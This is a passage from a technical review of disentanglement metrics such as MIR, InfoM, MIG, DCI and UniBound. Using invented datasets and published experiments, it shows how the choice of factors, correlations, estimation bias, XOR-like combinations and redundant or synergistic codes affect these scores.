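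One dataset may have several reasonable lists of factors. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) gives the example of pictures whose factors could be shape, colour and position, or shape, hue, saturation and two coordinates. It counts a model as disentangled if the model recovers any one of the plausible lists. An evaluator who takes this view should publish the score for every list, since reporting only the highest would reward trying many lists.

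### Changing the axes

Colour has several standard coordinate systems. Switching red, green and blue light on or off independently gives a palette of eight colours. A unit that follows the red light carries 1 bit about red and none about green or blue, so it scores 1.

The same colours also have a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Black and white have no hue, which can count as a seventh value. The red unit carries 0.75 bits about hue, 0.14 bits about brightness and nothing about saturation. Its score falls to 0.77 under MIR and 0.28 under InfoM. InfoM gives brightness more weight because brightness has little entropy, since black is the only dark colour. If the three lights are the factors instead, a unit that follows hue carries 0.75 bits about each light and scores 0.

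Hue, saturation and brightness are not independent in this palette, which contributes to the difference. But a change of axes can have the same effect even when the factors within each set are independent. Suppose an object's horizontal and vertical positions are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. Its positions along the two diagonals are then independent too. A unit that copies the horizontal position with very little noise scores 1 against horizontal and vertical. Its correlation with each diagonal is about 0.71, which corresponds to half a bit of mutual information. Because it has the same mutual information with both diagonals, it scores 0 against them.

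The statistics of the factors therefore don't determine which axes are the true ones. In *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, Michlo, Klein and James (2022) propose a reason why VAEs still often match the labelled axes. A VAE places images close together in its code if they differ little pixel by pixel, and in the standard datasets these distances happen to follow the labelled factors. To test this, they built a dataset in which all images along a factor were equally far apart in pixels, as pictures of a chess piece on different squares would be. VAE-based methods failed to recover its factors until Michlo and colleagues changed the loss function that compares the images. A high score on a standard benchmark may therefore partly reflect how the benchmark's makers drew and labelled the images.

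The choice of factors also limits comparisons between models. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), which does not use mutual information, tested how well large image models separate hue, saturation and brightness. DINO did well, while ViT and I-JEPA did poorly. The ranking might be different for red, green and blue.

### Listing a factor twice

If a list contains both the name of a colour and its paint code, every unit that encodes colour has two equal entries. U1's share falls from 1 to 0.5, which rescales to 0.33 with four factors. Since all three units carry information about colour, MIR falls from 0.50 to 0.19. Listing size twice instead affects only U4's row and reduces MIR to 0.48.

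Duplicates are harder to notice when they have different names and scales. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measurable factors: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. Resistance also determines temperature, so any unit has the same mutual information with both. A network might still develop a unit for voltage without being given Ohm's law, and Joshi and colleagues consider such a unit correct. In their view, the right level of description depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation.

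Exact duplicates are easy to deal with, because an evaluator who spots them can delete one. Partial overlap needs a different approach.

### Correlated factors

Suppose two binary factors agree on 90% of inputs, and a unit copies the first. The unit carries 1 bit about the first factor. Its activity also predicts the second factor correctly 90% of the time, so it carries 0.53 bits about that one. The first factor's share of the total is 1/1.53 = 0.65, and the unit's rescaled score is 0.31, although it encodes a single factor. The score would be 0.79 if the factors agreed 70% of the time, and 0.04 if they agreed 99% of the time.

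*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* predicts that energy-efficient networks keep correlated factors in separate units as long as nearly all combinations of the factors' extreme values still occur. InfoM could not test this prediction, because correlation would lower the score even if each unit still encoded only one factor.

The solution was to replace mutual information with *conditional* mutual information, which measures how closely two variables are related once a third is known. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) illustrates the need for it with chocolate consumption, which is higher in countries with more Nobel laureates per head. The relationship might disappear among equally rich countries.

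For each unit and factor, the paper conditions on all the other factors, using the identity

I(factor; unit | other factors) = I(all factors; unit) − I(other factors; unit)

In the example, the unit carries 1 bit about the two factors together and 0.53 bits about the second alone. The conditional entry for the first factor is therefore 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. The entry for the second is 1 − 1 = 0, because the unit gives no further information about it once the first is known. Dividing the first entry by the first factor's entropy given the second, also 0.47 bits, normalises it to 1. The rest of the calculation is the same as for InfoM, and the unit scores 1.

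The next table adds a mixed unit, which copies the first factor on a random three quarters of the inputs and the second factor on the rest.

| Unit | Agreement between factors | InfoM | Conditional InfoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the first factor | 50% (independent) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copies the first factor | 90% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 50% (independent) | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Mixed | 90% | 0.15 | 0.55 |

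Conditional InfoM hardly changes with the correlation between the factors. But it differs from InfoM even when the factors are independent, because knowing one factor can make the unit's activity more informative about the other. Conditional scores on a new dataset therefore aren't comparable with InfoM scores from older papers.

Researchers disagree about how to score a mixed unit when its factors are correlated, though both sides give a pure unit a score of 1. Joshi and colleagues want a metric to depend only on the network, not on correlations in the data. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* argues that the score should rise with the correlation, because most of the information the unit carries about the second factor is then also information about the first. The second view makes sense if the goal is only to predict a factor from a unit on similar data. The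 first seems better for labelling units, since a label should still be right when the factors are no longer correlated.

### Estimating conditional information

The calculation involves several factors at once, so the paper treats each combination of their values as a value of a single discrete variable. It then applies Ross's nearest-neighbour method to continuous units. The factors therefore have to be discrete.

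The number of combinations grows quickly, from 64 in the invented dataset to 737,280 in dSprites. A random sample of 10,000 dSprites images contains hardly any combination more than once, but Ross's method needs several images of each. Histogram estimates also become more biased. For a noise unit in the invented dataset, the upward bias of the conditional entry is 8 times that of the ordinary entry for colour and 32 times for size. The paper's image experiment avoided much of this by fixing three of the nine factors in Isaac3D, which left a complete set of 12,288 images.

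Strong correlations between factors also make the normalised entries sensitive to estimation error. If two binary factors agree 99% of the time, knowing one leaves only 0.08 bits of entropy in the other. An error of 0.01 bits in the estimate then changes the normalised entry by 0.12. In the circuit, any two of current, resistance and voltage determine the third, so no entropy remains and the entry is 0/0. Conditional InfoM is therefore undefined for a unit that follows any of them.

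The paper's linear version measures how much a unit's activity improves a regression's prediction of all the factors, then subtracts the improvement for all the factors but one. The regression is logistic for discrete factors and linear for continuous ones, so it does not need repeated combinations of factor values. The paper introduced this version for networks trained to report the factors through a linear readout, since such a network can't use information in any other form.

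Neuroscientists have to deal with both overlapping and correlated variables. In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in the hippocampus of 16 mice against 17 variables, including position, speed, rest and freezing. Of the selective neurons, 19.0% appeared selective for two or more variables. Some variables overlap by definition because freezing is part of rest and speed defines the states of movement. For these pairs, the researchers used fixed rules, set in advance, to choose which variable to credit. Conditional mutual information helped them resolve the other pairs. This procedure reclassified a large fraction of the cases of apparent mixed selectivity.

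Pospelov and colleagues derived the rules from preliminary analyses of their own datasets. The rules are a sensible way to avoid 0/0, but they are also a choice of factors, and another laboratory could reasonably prioritize speed over running.

### Scoring two factors at a time

A score over a long list of factors can hide a problem with a few of them. To look for such problems, Gupta and colleagues scored their dSprites β-VAE on pairs of factors. They tested three pairs besides scale and orientation, which left only one latent active. The mean share in the last column is calculated from InfoM with 10 bins.

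| Varying factors | Images | InfoM, 10 bins | InfoM, 50 bins | Mean share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Full dataset | 0.823 | 0.709 | 0.86 |
| Horizontal and vertical position | 1,024 | 0.666 | 0.598 | 0.83 |
| Orientation and shape | 120 | 0.473 | 0.203 | 0.74 |
| Scale and shape | 18 | 0.241 | 0.017 | 0.62 |

The score for the two positions looks much worse than the score for all five factors, but the mean shares are nearly the same. Most of the drop comes from the correction for the number of factors, which subtracts 1/2 for a pair and only 1/5 for the full list. (The paper's text exempts the two positions from the general drop, although its table shows one.)

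The other two pairs have lower shares, but Gupta and colleagues drew only qualitative conclusions because having so few images biases the entries upward. Inflated entries can lower InfoM. With 18 images and 50 bins, nearly every image falls in its own bin, so any latent that varies appears to determine both scale and shape. Both normalised entries then approach 1, and InfoM approaches 0. The figure of 0.017 is therefore mostly an effect of the binning, and the figure of 0.241 is probably partly an effect of it too.

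The idea behind the experiment is still sound. Gupta and colleagues argue that well-separated factors, such as the two positions, raise the average and conceal failures elsewhere. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports a similar result for networks trained on data in which two factors were correlated. Over the full list of factors, the standard metrics showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger. For the two correlated factors alone, DCI did track the entanglement, but the other metrics showed weak trends or none.

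Rendering new images with a program, as was done for the 100,000 images of FactoShapes, can avoid small subsets. Another option is to keep all the images and compute the score from two columns of the full information table, but the other factors still vary and act as noise.

### The range of each factor

Holding a factor constant in the evaluation sample affects the score in the same way as omitting it, and letting it vary only a little has nearly the same effect. Suppose a unit's activity is the sum of an object's horizontal and vertical positions, which are independent and normally distributed. If both have the same spread, the unit carries half a bit about each and scores 0. If the evaluator halves the spread of the vertical position, the unit still computes the same sum, but it now carries 1.16 bits about the horizontal position and 0.16 bits about the vertical, and its score rises to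 0.76. If the vertical spread is a tenth of the original, the score is above 0.99.

Standard datasets fix these ranges in advance, usually with all values equally likely. Someone who plans to use a network on other data should therefore match the ranges in the evaluation sample to that data, or at least state the ranges used.

The range of the factors during training can change the units themselves. In one experiment in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, a network was given images with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine places within that region. When the two answers were independent, separate units encoded them. Removing combinations from one corner of the 9 × 9 grid of answers led to units that encoded both, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not, even though this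 also made the answers dependent.

Activity cannot be negative, so a unit that adds two factors needs a baseline high enough for the case in which both are at their lowest. If this combination never occurs, the baseline can be lower, and mixing the factors in one unit saves energy. A low score may therefore result from gaps in the training data.

### When no complete list exists

Nobody knows all the factors behind ordinary photographs or text, or even how many there are. For a language model, an evaluator can score units only against concepts that someone has labelled, so a score of 0.7 is relative to those concepts.

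To test how much a score depends on the list of factors, one can delete each factor in turn and recompute the score. If the score changes as much as it did for the three example units, it should not be quoted without the list. If it barely changes, the result is more robust, but the test can't show the effect of a factor that was never on the list.

An evaluator can also generate sentences from a template so that they vary only in, for example, tense, number and topic, with every combination equally common. The list of factors is then complete, but the score applies only to sentences of that kind. Templates also make it easy to produce enough examples. In tests by Joshi and colleagues with five factors, InfoM was undefined with 50 samples, and metrics based on mutual information needed about 500 for trustworthy estimates.

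Finally, the evaluator can measure how much of a unit's activity remains unexplained by the listed factors. If the input fully determines the activity, any entropy that remains when all the listed factors are known comes from something unlisted. With size missing from the list, colour and shape explain at most half of U4's entropy, so an evaluator could tell that a factor is missing but not which one. As with minimality, the result depends on the bins. Even when the listed factors explain all of the activity, they may not be the right axes. For example, red, green and blue together fully explain a unit that responds only to colour, and so do hue, saturation and brightness.

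## Kinds of encoding that the score misjudges

An information table relates only one unit to one factor at a time, even with perfect estimates and a complete list of independent factors. A unit can depend on a combination of factors without carrying information about any one of them, and several units can together encode a factor that none of them encodes alone. MIR and InfoM don't measure either kind of encoding.

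### Combinations of factors

Suppose pictures vary in three fair binary factors: object size (small or large), side (left or right) and background (light or dark). A unit is on for large objects on the left and small objects on the right, and off otherwise, so its activity is the *exclusive-or* (XOR) of size and side. Whether the unit is on or off, both sizes and both sides remain equally likely, so its entries for size and side are zero. But size and side together fully determine its activity, so it carries 1 bit about the pair.

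The unit's row contains only zeros, like that of a dead unit, and its share is 0/0. The score is more misleading if the unit also depends faintly on the third factor, background. Suppose that on a random 10% of pictures the unit instead follows the background, and is on if the background is light. It then matches the background 55% of the time and carries 0.007 bits about it. It still carries no information about size or side alone, but 0.71 bits about the two together. Because its only non-zero entry is for background, MIR and InfoM both give it a perfect score as a background unit, although it carries about 100 times as much information about size and side together. A significance test would not exclude the unit, because with 10,000 pictures and two bins its background entry is about 100 times the expected bias.

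The conditional version of InfoM, designed for correlated factors, detects the problem. Given the other two factors, the unit provides 0.76 bits about size, 0.76 about side and 0.05 about background, so it scores 0.23 instead of 1.

Most units that encode a combination of factors also carry some information about individual factors, which shows up in the table. For example, a unit that is on only for large objects on the left carries 0.31 bits about size, 0.31 bits about side and 0.81 bits about the pair. MIR correctly scores it as a mixture of size and side, even though the two separate entries add up to only 0.62 bits.

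The XOR unit could also count as selective under a different list of factors. Whether size and side "match" in the way that turns the unit on is a fair binary variable, independent of size. Size and match together determine the side, so an evaluator could replace side with match and still have a complete list of independent factors. The XOR unit would then score 1, and a unit that followed the side would have a row of zeros.

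Neuroscientists describe neurons that respond to several variables as having *mixed selectivity*. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* calls it nonlinear if the features interact, so that the response to a combination of them is not the sum of the responses to each. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* found interactions between three stimulus features in every neuron it analysed from V2, an area of the visual cortex. MIR wouldn't necessarily misjudge all those neurons, because the unit for large objects on the left also has an interaction, and its entries are well above zero.

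Such neurons can be useful. No linear readout can compute XOR from one neuron for size and another for side, but *Visual perceptual learning of feature conjunctions leverages non-linear mixed selectivity* points out that a linear decoder can read XOR directly from nonlinear mixed units. Whittington and colleagues suggest that mixed selectivity may suit heavily practised tasks with few types of trial, which an animal can solve by recognising the trial type. Tasks that require new combinations of familiar factors may favour separate neurons for each factor.

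### Information spread over several units

A code can also represent a factor only in the combination of several units. Suppose one unit is on or off with equal probability, and a second is the XOR of the first unit and the object's size. Neither unit alone carries any information about size, but together they determine it.

Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, analyse such codes by comparing one unit with all the remaining units. They divide the information that the whole code carries about a factor into four parts:

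- information *unique* to the unit
- information unique to the rest of the code
- *redundant* information, which the unit and the rest both carry
- *synergistic* information, which is available only from the unit and the rest together.

Three equations connect these parts to mutual information:

I(factor; unit) = unique to unit + redundant

I(factor; rest) = unique to rest + redundant

I(factor; unit and rest) = sum of all four parts

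*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives an example that separates unique, redundant and synergistic information. Adapted to units, the example has a factor made up of three independent bits. The unit carries the first bit, the second bit, and the XOR of the third bit with a coin flip. The rest of the code carries the second bit and the coin flip. The first bit is therefore unique to the unit, the second is redundant, and the third is synergistic.

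Three equations generally cannot determine four unknowns, so another definition is needed. Researchers have proposed many, and *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews which desirable properties can hold together. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) notes that defining synergy would work as well as defining redundancy.

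Tokui and Sato avoid the choice by calculating the range that each part can have under any definition, provided no part is negative. In the three-bit example, the three mutual informations are 2, 1 and 3 bits. These totals narrow the unique information only to between 1 and 2 bits, and the redundant and synergistic information each to between 0 and 1 bit. Adding one bit each of redundancy and synergy, while removing one bit of unique information from each side, leaves the totals unchanged.

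Their metric, *UniBound*, is based on the lower limit for unique information:

UniBound = average over factors of max [I(factor; unit) − I(factor; rest)] / H(factor)

This score takes the maximum over units and counts negative differences as zero. It is designed for codes that contain each factor twice, once in a unit of its own and once in a rotated copy of the whole code. The rotated units together duplicate the whole code, but each carries only a little information about any one factor, so adding them barely changes MIG.

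They calculated the effect exactly for five normally distributed factors, each encoded by one unit with a little noise. The table gives MIG and UniBound as fractions of their values for this original code. The MIR column is calculated from the mutual information in their model.

| Code | MIG | UniBound | MIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With an exact copy of each unit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
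| With a rotated copy of the code | 0.90 | 0 | 0.62 |
| With strong noise added, and the noise stored in five further units | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |

By design, MIR does not penalise exact copies, but it does penalise the rotated copy because the rotated units mix factors. MIR fails in the last row, where it remains at 1 even though each of the original units keeps only 2% of its information. They lose the rest because the added noise has three times the spread of the factors. The code as a whole loses no information, because subtracting the stored noise recovers the original activity. MIR remains at 1 because the share does not depend on how strongly a unit is tuned, and the five noise units drop out because their rows of mutual-information values are all zeros.

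Tokui and Sato then tested four kinds of VAE on dSprites and Shapes3D, keeping the best four of eight training runs for each metric. On dSprites, FactorVAE had a higher MIG than β-VAE but a low UniBound, because it tended to encode factors redundantly across several latents. β-TCVAE separated scale and both positions but encoded orientation synergistically. Models with similar scores can need different remedies, because redundancy implies that latents depend on one another, while synergy can occur even among independent latents.

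*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* predicts that neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity are synergistic, while purely selective neurons carry mostly unique and redundant information. It leaves testing this prediction to future work.

UniBound cannot replace MIR, because it measures whether a factor is confined to one unit without checking whether that unit also encodes other factors. The compact code from the first section, in which B2 mixes shape and size, has a UniBound of 1. Tokui and Sato acknowledge this limitation. UniBound also requires the mutual information between a factor and nearly the whole code. They could calculate this from the known noise distributions of a VAE, but for most other networks an evaluator would have to estimate it in many dimensions.

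### Matching factors to units

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, 2023) points out that metrics such as MIG pick the most informative unit for each factor separately, so they can pick the same unit for more than one factor.

One example uses blue and yellow squares and circles. The first unit is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random for the other two combinations, so it predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each. The second unit is pure noise. If the second unit comes to predict shape alone, with 70% accuracy, the code is closer to having one unit per factor. But MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13, because the gap between the two units' information about shape shrinks. MIR instead rises from 0 to 0.5, because the second unit now counts in the average and all its information is about one factor.

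Second, metrics miss a factor encoded as the XOR of two other units, as in the coin-flip example. MIR has this failure too.

Mahon and colleagues propose two metrics that address these failures. Both first match each factor to a different unit, so as to maximize the total mutual information of the pairs. *Single-neuron classification* (SNC) measures how accurately the matched unit alone predicts its factor, after correcting for chance. *Neuron knockout* (NK) is the drop in accuracy from a nonlinear predictor trained on all the units to one trained on all except the matched unit. Both should be high if each factor has its own unit. The next table gives their results for a β-VAE, in per cent and averaged over factors.

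| Dataset | SNC | Linear predictor, all units | Nonlinear predictor, all units | NK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 24.8 | 46.2 | 89.4 | 39.9 |
| Shapes3D | 19.9 | 79.0 | 99.8 | 8.0 |
| MPI3D | 32.6 | 51.3 | 91.3 | 19.8 |

On Shapes3D, removing the unit matched to a factor only slightly reduced how well the remaining units could predict that factor. Mahon and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of nonlinear encodings spread over many units. The gap between the two predictors supports this interpretation, but the low NK alone would not, because duplicating every unit would also reduce NK to about zero.

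They also tested whether the metrics predict *compositional generalisation*, the ability to recognise new combinations of familiar features. They left certain combinations of shape and size out of training and measured how well a classifier recognised them from the code. Across six models and three datasets, accuracy correlated with SNC at 0.85, NK at 0.72 and MIG at 0.57. On Shapes3D alone, the correlation with MIG was 0.80, much closer to SNC's 0.85. Since accuracy on the other two datasets was close to chance, the evidence that SNC predicts better comes mainly from six models on one dataset.

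### Spirals and circles

Whittington and colleagues warn that MIR could behave pathologically for "spiral shaped functions", but give no example. One possible example is a unit that responds to the position of an object, which can be in any of eight directions from the centre of a picture and at any of eight distances. The unit's activity is the sum of the direction number and the distance number, starting again at 0 after 7, so positions with the same activity form a spiral in the picture. For any given direction, all eight activity levels are equally likely, and the same is true for any given distance. The unit therefore carries no information about either factor alone, but 3 bits about the two together. It is a version of XOR with more values, and a slight dependence on a third factor would again produce a perfect share.

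Cyclic factors, such as hue, cause a different problem. Gupta and colleagues trained a β-VAE on their images, which varied in hue and size. Two latents shared hue, with one removing 67% of the uncertainty about it and the other 58%. Yet the model's InfoM was about 0.98, which might suggest one latent for hue and one for size.

When the researchers varied the better latent, the object's colour went from green or cyan at one end to red or magenta at the other. Depending on the starting image, it passed through either yellow and orange or blue and purple. Most values of the latent therefore correspond to two hues on opposite sides of the colour circle, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. If hue has ten equal bins, or 3.3 bits of entropy, a latent that perfectly encodes everything except the side of the circle removes 70% of the uncertainty, close to the measured 67%. With 50 bins it would remove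 82%, so readers need the number of bins to interpret the percentage.

Both latents encode hue and little else, so InfoM is not wrong here, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the score that a single latent controls hue. No latent on a straight scale can represent the whole circle of hues without a break. Gupta and colleagues' proposed method, *FactoMap*, has a hue coordinate that removes 89% of the uncertainty, but they specified its circular shape in advance.

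In dSprites, the image doesn't always determine a shape's orientation. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, while a heart does so only after a full turn. If the 40 orientations are evenly spaced, the image leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about a square's orientation, 1 bit for an ellipse and none for a heart. The average over the three shapes is 1 bit of the original 5.3, so even a perfect code could remove only about 81% of the uncertainty about orientation.

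### Lost factors

Without A4, the modular code from the first section no longer encodes size, but its MIR is still 1. Even a network whose units all encode size would score 1, because MIR averages over rows and so does not detect an empty column.

The theory behind MIR also treats selectivity and coverage as separate properties. The first theorem of Whittington and colleagues fixes only the total variance of the neurons' activity, so a network that encodes a single factor can satisfy it. Their second theorem requires the neurons to predict the data exactly, so it also implies that every factor is represented.

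### Companion checks

Three additional measurements detect most of these cases. The simplest, which Gupta and colleagues recommend, is the largest normalised entry in each factor's column. A low value can mean either that the factor is lost or that several units share it. In the modular code from the first section, the largest entry for shape is only 0.5 because A2 and A3 each supply half of the information.

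Explicitness helps to distinguish these possibilities, since a predictor that uses all the units can combine A2 and A3. Low explicitness also indicated a problem in the dSprites experiment by Gupta and colleagues, where InfoM was 0.84 for scale and orientation although no latent encoded orientation. Explicitness by linear regression was 0.51 for this pair, compared with 0.99 or more for the two pairs without orientation.

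Explicitness depends on the type of predictor. On the images of hue and size, it was 0.95 with a linear classifier but 0.79 with linear regression (at β = 0.3), because a regression on the hue number treats the two ends of the colour circle as far apart when they are nearly the same hue. Predicting the sine and cosine of the hue angle would avoid this problem. A linear predictor also fails on XOR codes, so it is worth training a nonlinear one as well.

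The third check looks for combinations of factors within a unit:

surplus = I(factor 1 and factor 2; unit) − I(factor 1; unit) − I(factor 2; unit)

For independent factors, the surplus cannot be negative, and it is zero for a unit that depends on only one factor. The next table shows the results of the checks for four codes for the dataset whose factors are size, side and background. All four codes have a MIR of 1 once units with all-zero rows are excluded.

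| Units in the code | Best entry for size, side, background | Factors a linear predictor can read | Largest surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each factor | 1, 1, 1 | All three | 0 |
| Three copies of a size unit | 1, 0, 0 | Size | 0 |
| Size, side, and their XOR with a faint dependence on background | 1, 1, 0.007 | Size and side | 0.71 bits |
| Side, background, a coin flip, and the XOR of the coin flip and size | 0, 1, 1 | Side and background | 0 |

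In the last code, a nonlinear predictor would recover size, which shows that the factor is hidden rather than lost.

Estimating the surplus takes more data than estimating the ordinary table. In the original invented dataset, a noise unit has an expected surplus of about 0.03 bits for colour and shape with 10,000 images and 20 bins. The two coordinates of the robot arm in MPI3D have 1,600 combinations, so 10,000 images would provide only about six images of each combination. The number of factor pairs also grows, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten.

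Checking pairs misses combinations of three or more factors. For example, a unit that is on when an odd number of three binary factors are on carries no information about any pair. If the listed factors fully determine a unit's activity, the evaluator can look for these combinations by comparing the unit's entropy with the sum of the mutual-information scores in its row. If the factors are also independent, any entropy above that sum must come from combinations, but the comparison does not identify which factors are involved.

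## Comparison with other disentanglement metrics

Few papers report MIR or InfoM, so comparing a network with published ones usually means comparing metrics as well. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) in 25, R² in 9 and DCI in 2.

### How the alternatives work

MIG compares entries within a column of the information table:

MIG = average over factors of (largest entry − second-largest entry) / H(factor)

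Chen and colleagues considered averaging the largest normalised entries without subtracting anything. They added the subtraction to lower the score of rotated codes, in which every unit carries a fair amount of information about several factors, and of codes in which several units carry the same factor.

SAP (separated attribute predictability) computes the same gap as MIG, but replaces mutual information with the R² of a linear regression that predicts the factor from one unit, or with a classifier's accuracy if the factor is categorical. Because the regression is linear, SAP can be low for a perfect code. In an example from *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, each of two units is the fifteenth power of a different factor. Each unit determines its factor exactly, but SAP is 0.32. The linear regression also makes SAP less sensitive than MIG to nonlinear copies of a factor. If a code contains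 both a factor and its fifteenth power, the gap for that factor is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 under SAP and 0 under MIG.

DCI trains a predictor for each factor on all the units together, then measures how important each unit was to the prediction. Importance is the size of the unit's weight if the predictor is a lasso (a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero), or the unit's contribution to the splits if the predictor uses decision trees. These values form a table like the information table. DCI *disentanglement* applies the entropy score to the rows and weights each unit by its total importance. *Completeness* does the same for the columns, and *informativeness* is the predictor's performance.

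DCI can overlook informative units, as in the vowel experiment above. In tests by Carbonneau and colleagues, lasso-based completeness was a perfect 1.0 even when two or four identical units encoded each factor, because the lasso used one copy and discarded the rest. With a random forest, completeness was 0.7 for two copies and 0.4 for four.

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, named after the types of network they were introduced with, both require the evaluator to generate images with one factor held fixed while the others vary. For the BetaVAE score, the evaluator draws pairs of images that share the value of one factor, takes the absolute difference between their codes, and averages it over a batch of pairs. Units that encode the fixed factor should differ less between the two images than other units do. A linear classifier then predicts from these averages which factor was fixed, and its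 accuracy is the score.

The FactorVAE score uses batches of images that share one value of a factor. It divides each unit's variance within the batch by its variance over the whole dataset and picks the unit with the lowest ratio. A majority vote assigns each unit to the factor that was most often fixed when that unit was picked. The score is the accuracy of these assignments on new batches. In the compact code from the first section, B2 encodes both shape and size. The vote can assign it to only one of them, so the assignments can be correct for at most two of the three factors.

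MCC pairs each factor with a different unit so as to make the average correlation as high as possible:

MCC = max over pairings of the average |correlation(factor, paired unit)|

The correlation can be Pearson's, for linear relationships, or Spearman's, which compares ranks and so also suits curved relationships that always rise or always fall. Linear R² is the proportion of a factor's variance that a linear regression on all the units explains, averaged over factors, so it doesn't require pairing units with factors. Hsu and colleagues show that their explicitness score, InfoE, equals R² when the factors are continuous.

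| Metric | What scores high | Several units for one factor | Several factors in one unit | Choices to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIR, InfoM | Each unit concerns one factor | No penalty | Penalised | Information estimator, rule for inactive units |
| MIG | Each factor is in one unit | 0 for exact copies | No penalty if no other unit carries them | Information estimator |
| SAP | One unit predicts each factor linearly | 0 for exact copies, less effect for nonlinear ones | No direct penalty | Classifier for categorical factors |
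| DCI disentanglement | Each unit helps to predict one factor | No penalty | Penalised | Type of predictor, tree depth or lasso strength |
| BetaVAE | All units together reveal the fixed factor | No penalty | Often no penalty | Batch size, number of batches, classifier |
| FactorVAE | The steadiest unit reveals the fixed factor | No penalty | Penalised if the factors share a steadiest unit | Batch size, number of batches, rule for inactive units |
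| MCC | Units match factors one to one | Ignores spare copies, penalises factors that need several units | Penalised, but less if the factors are correlated | Pearson or Spearman |
| Linear R² | A linear readout recovers every factor | No penalty | No penalty | Very few |

### Why MIG and MIR can disagree completely

MIG penalises copies of a unit, and MIR penalises mixed units. In the invented dataset, the two scores disagree completely if every factor has two identical units, or if the only active unit is the 64-level unit that encodes all three factors.

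| Code | MIG | MIR | InfoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit for each factor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical units for each factor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One unit for all factors | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* notes that any code with a single dimension is compact, which is the property MIG measures. The paper tested whether five metrics (BetaVAE, FactorVAE, DCI, SAP and MIG) score high for every code with the intended property and low for every code without it. Only MIG passed both tests, but it was tested as a measure of compactness, so this result doesn't make it a good measure of modularity.

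Carbonneau and colleagues point out that if a code has as many units as factors and represents every factor, perfect modularity implies perfect compactness, because each unit must encode a different factor. The reverse does not hold, since one unit could encode two factors and leave another unit unused.

### Tests on constructed codes

Several older papers tested metrics on codes with a known structure. The BetaVAE score did worst when units mixed factors. Carbonneau and colleagues built a code with eight factors and eight units, in which each unit was an even mixture of two neighbouring factors. Holding a factor fixed reduced the differences in two units, and each factor affected a different pair, so the classifier was always right and the score was perfect. MIG was 0 because two units shared each factor equally. MIR would be 0.43, since every unit has a share of 0.5 and there are eight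 factors.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* found the same weakness with three factors. When each unit copied one of two factors at random, the BetaVAE score was 0.997, while MIR would be 0.25. The paper also constructed a failure of the FactorVAE score from three normally distributed factors:

- unit 1 = 0.5 × factor 1 + 0.4 × factor 2 + 0.5 × factor 3
- unit 2 = 0.4 × factor 1 + 0.5 × factor 2 + 0.5 × factor 3
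- unit 3 = 0.4 × factor 1 + 0.4 × factor 2 + 0.6 × factor 3

The paper reports a score of 1, even though every unit depends heavily on all three factors. Holding factor 1 fixed leaves unit 1 with 62% of its usual variance and the other two units with 76%, so unit 1 varies least. In the same way, unit 2 varies least when factor 2 is fixed, and unit 3 varies least when factor 3 is fixed. The vote depends only on which unit varies least, however small the margin. The MIR computed from the exact mutual information is 0.18.

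The paper argues that DCI can be too strict. If there are 11 factors and each unit has 80% of its importance for one factor and 2% for each of the other ten, DCI disentanglement is only 0.60. An information table with the same proportions would have a MIR of 0.78. The scores differ because DCI's entropy formula lowers the score more than MIR's preferred-factor share does when a unit has small amounts spread across many other factors.

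Carbonneau and colleagues encoded angles as sines and cosines, which spreads each angle over two units. SAP and MIG are both supposed to measure compactness, but this encoding scored 0.6 on SAP and 0.0 on MIG. The higher SAP score was accidental. Over a full turn, the sine has an R² of 0.61 with the angle and the cosine has an R² of 0, so SAP treats the sine as the only relevant unit.

When Carbonneau and colleagues tested codes of pure noise, most metrics were close to 0, but lasso-based DCI was above 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness. The lasso sets some weights to zero and leaves others, which creates apparent preferences even though the predictions are poor. They did not test MIR. They divided every factor into ten bins, so estimation bias would be the same for every factor. If the units also had ten bins, MIR would be about 0.03 for noise, far below the 0.45 calculated earlier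 for factors with 8, 4 and 2 values. A noise test with factors that all have the same number of values can therefore understate MIR's bias.

Carbonneau and colleagues concluded that DCI with a random forest was the best all-round choice. It handled nonlinear relationships without bins and gave little weight to uninformative units, but it was by far the slowest metric they implemented and needed careful tuning. They expected an overfitted forest to underestimate modularity, while Hsu and colleagues warn that evaluators can easily overestimate it if they don't tune the maximum depth of the trees. Both errors are possible because a shallow tree can use only a few units, which concentrates the importance, whereas a deep one can also split on noise. Hsu and colleagues chose the depth that gave the best accuracy on held-out data.

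### Agreement on trained networks

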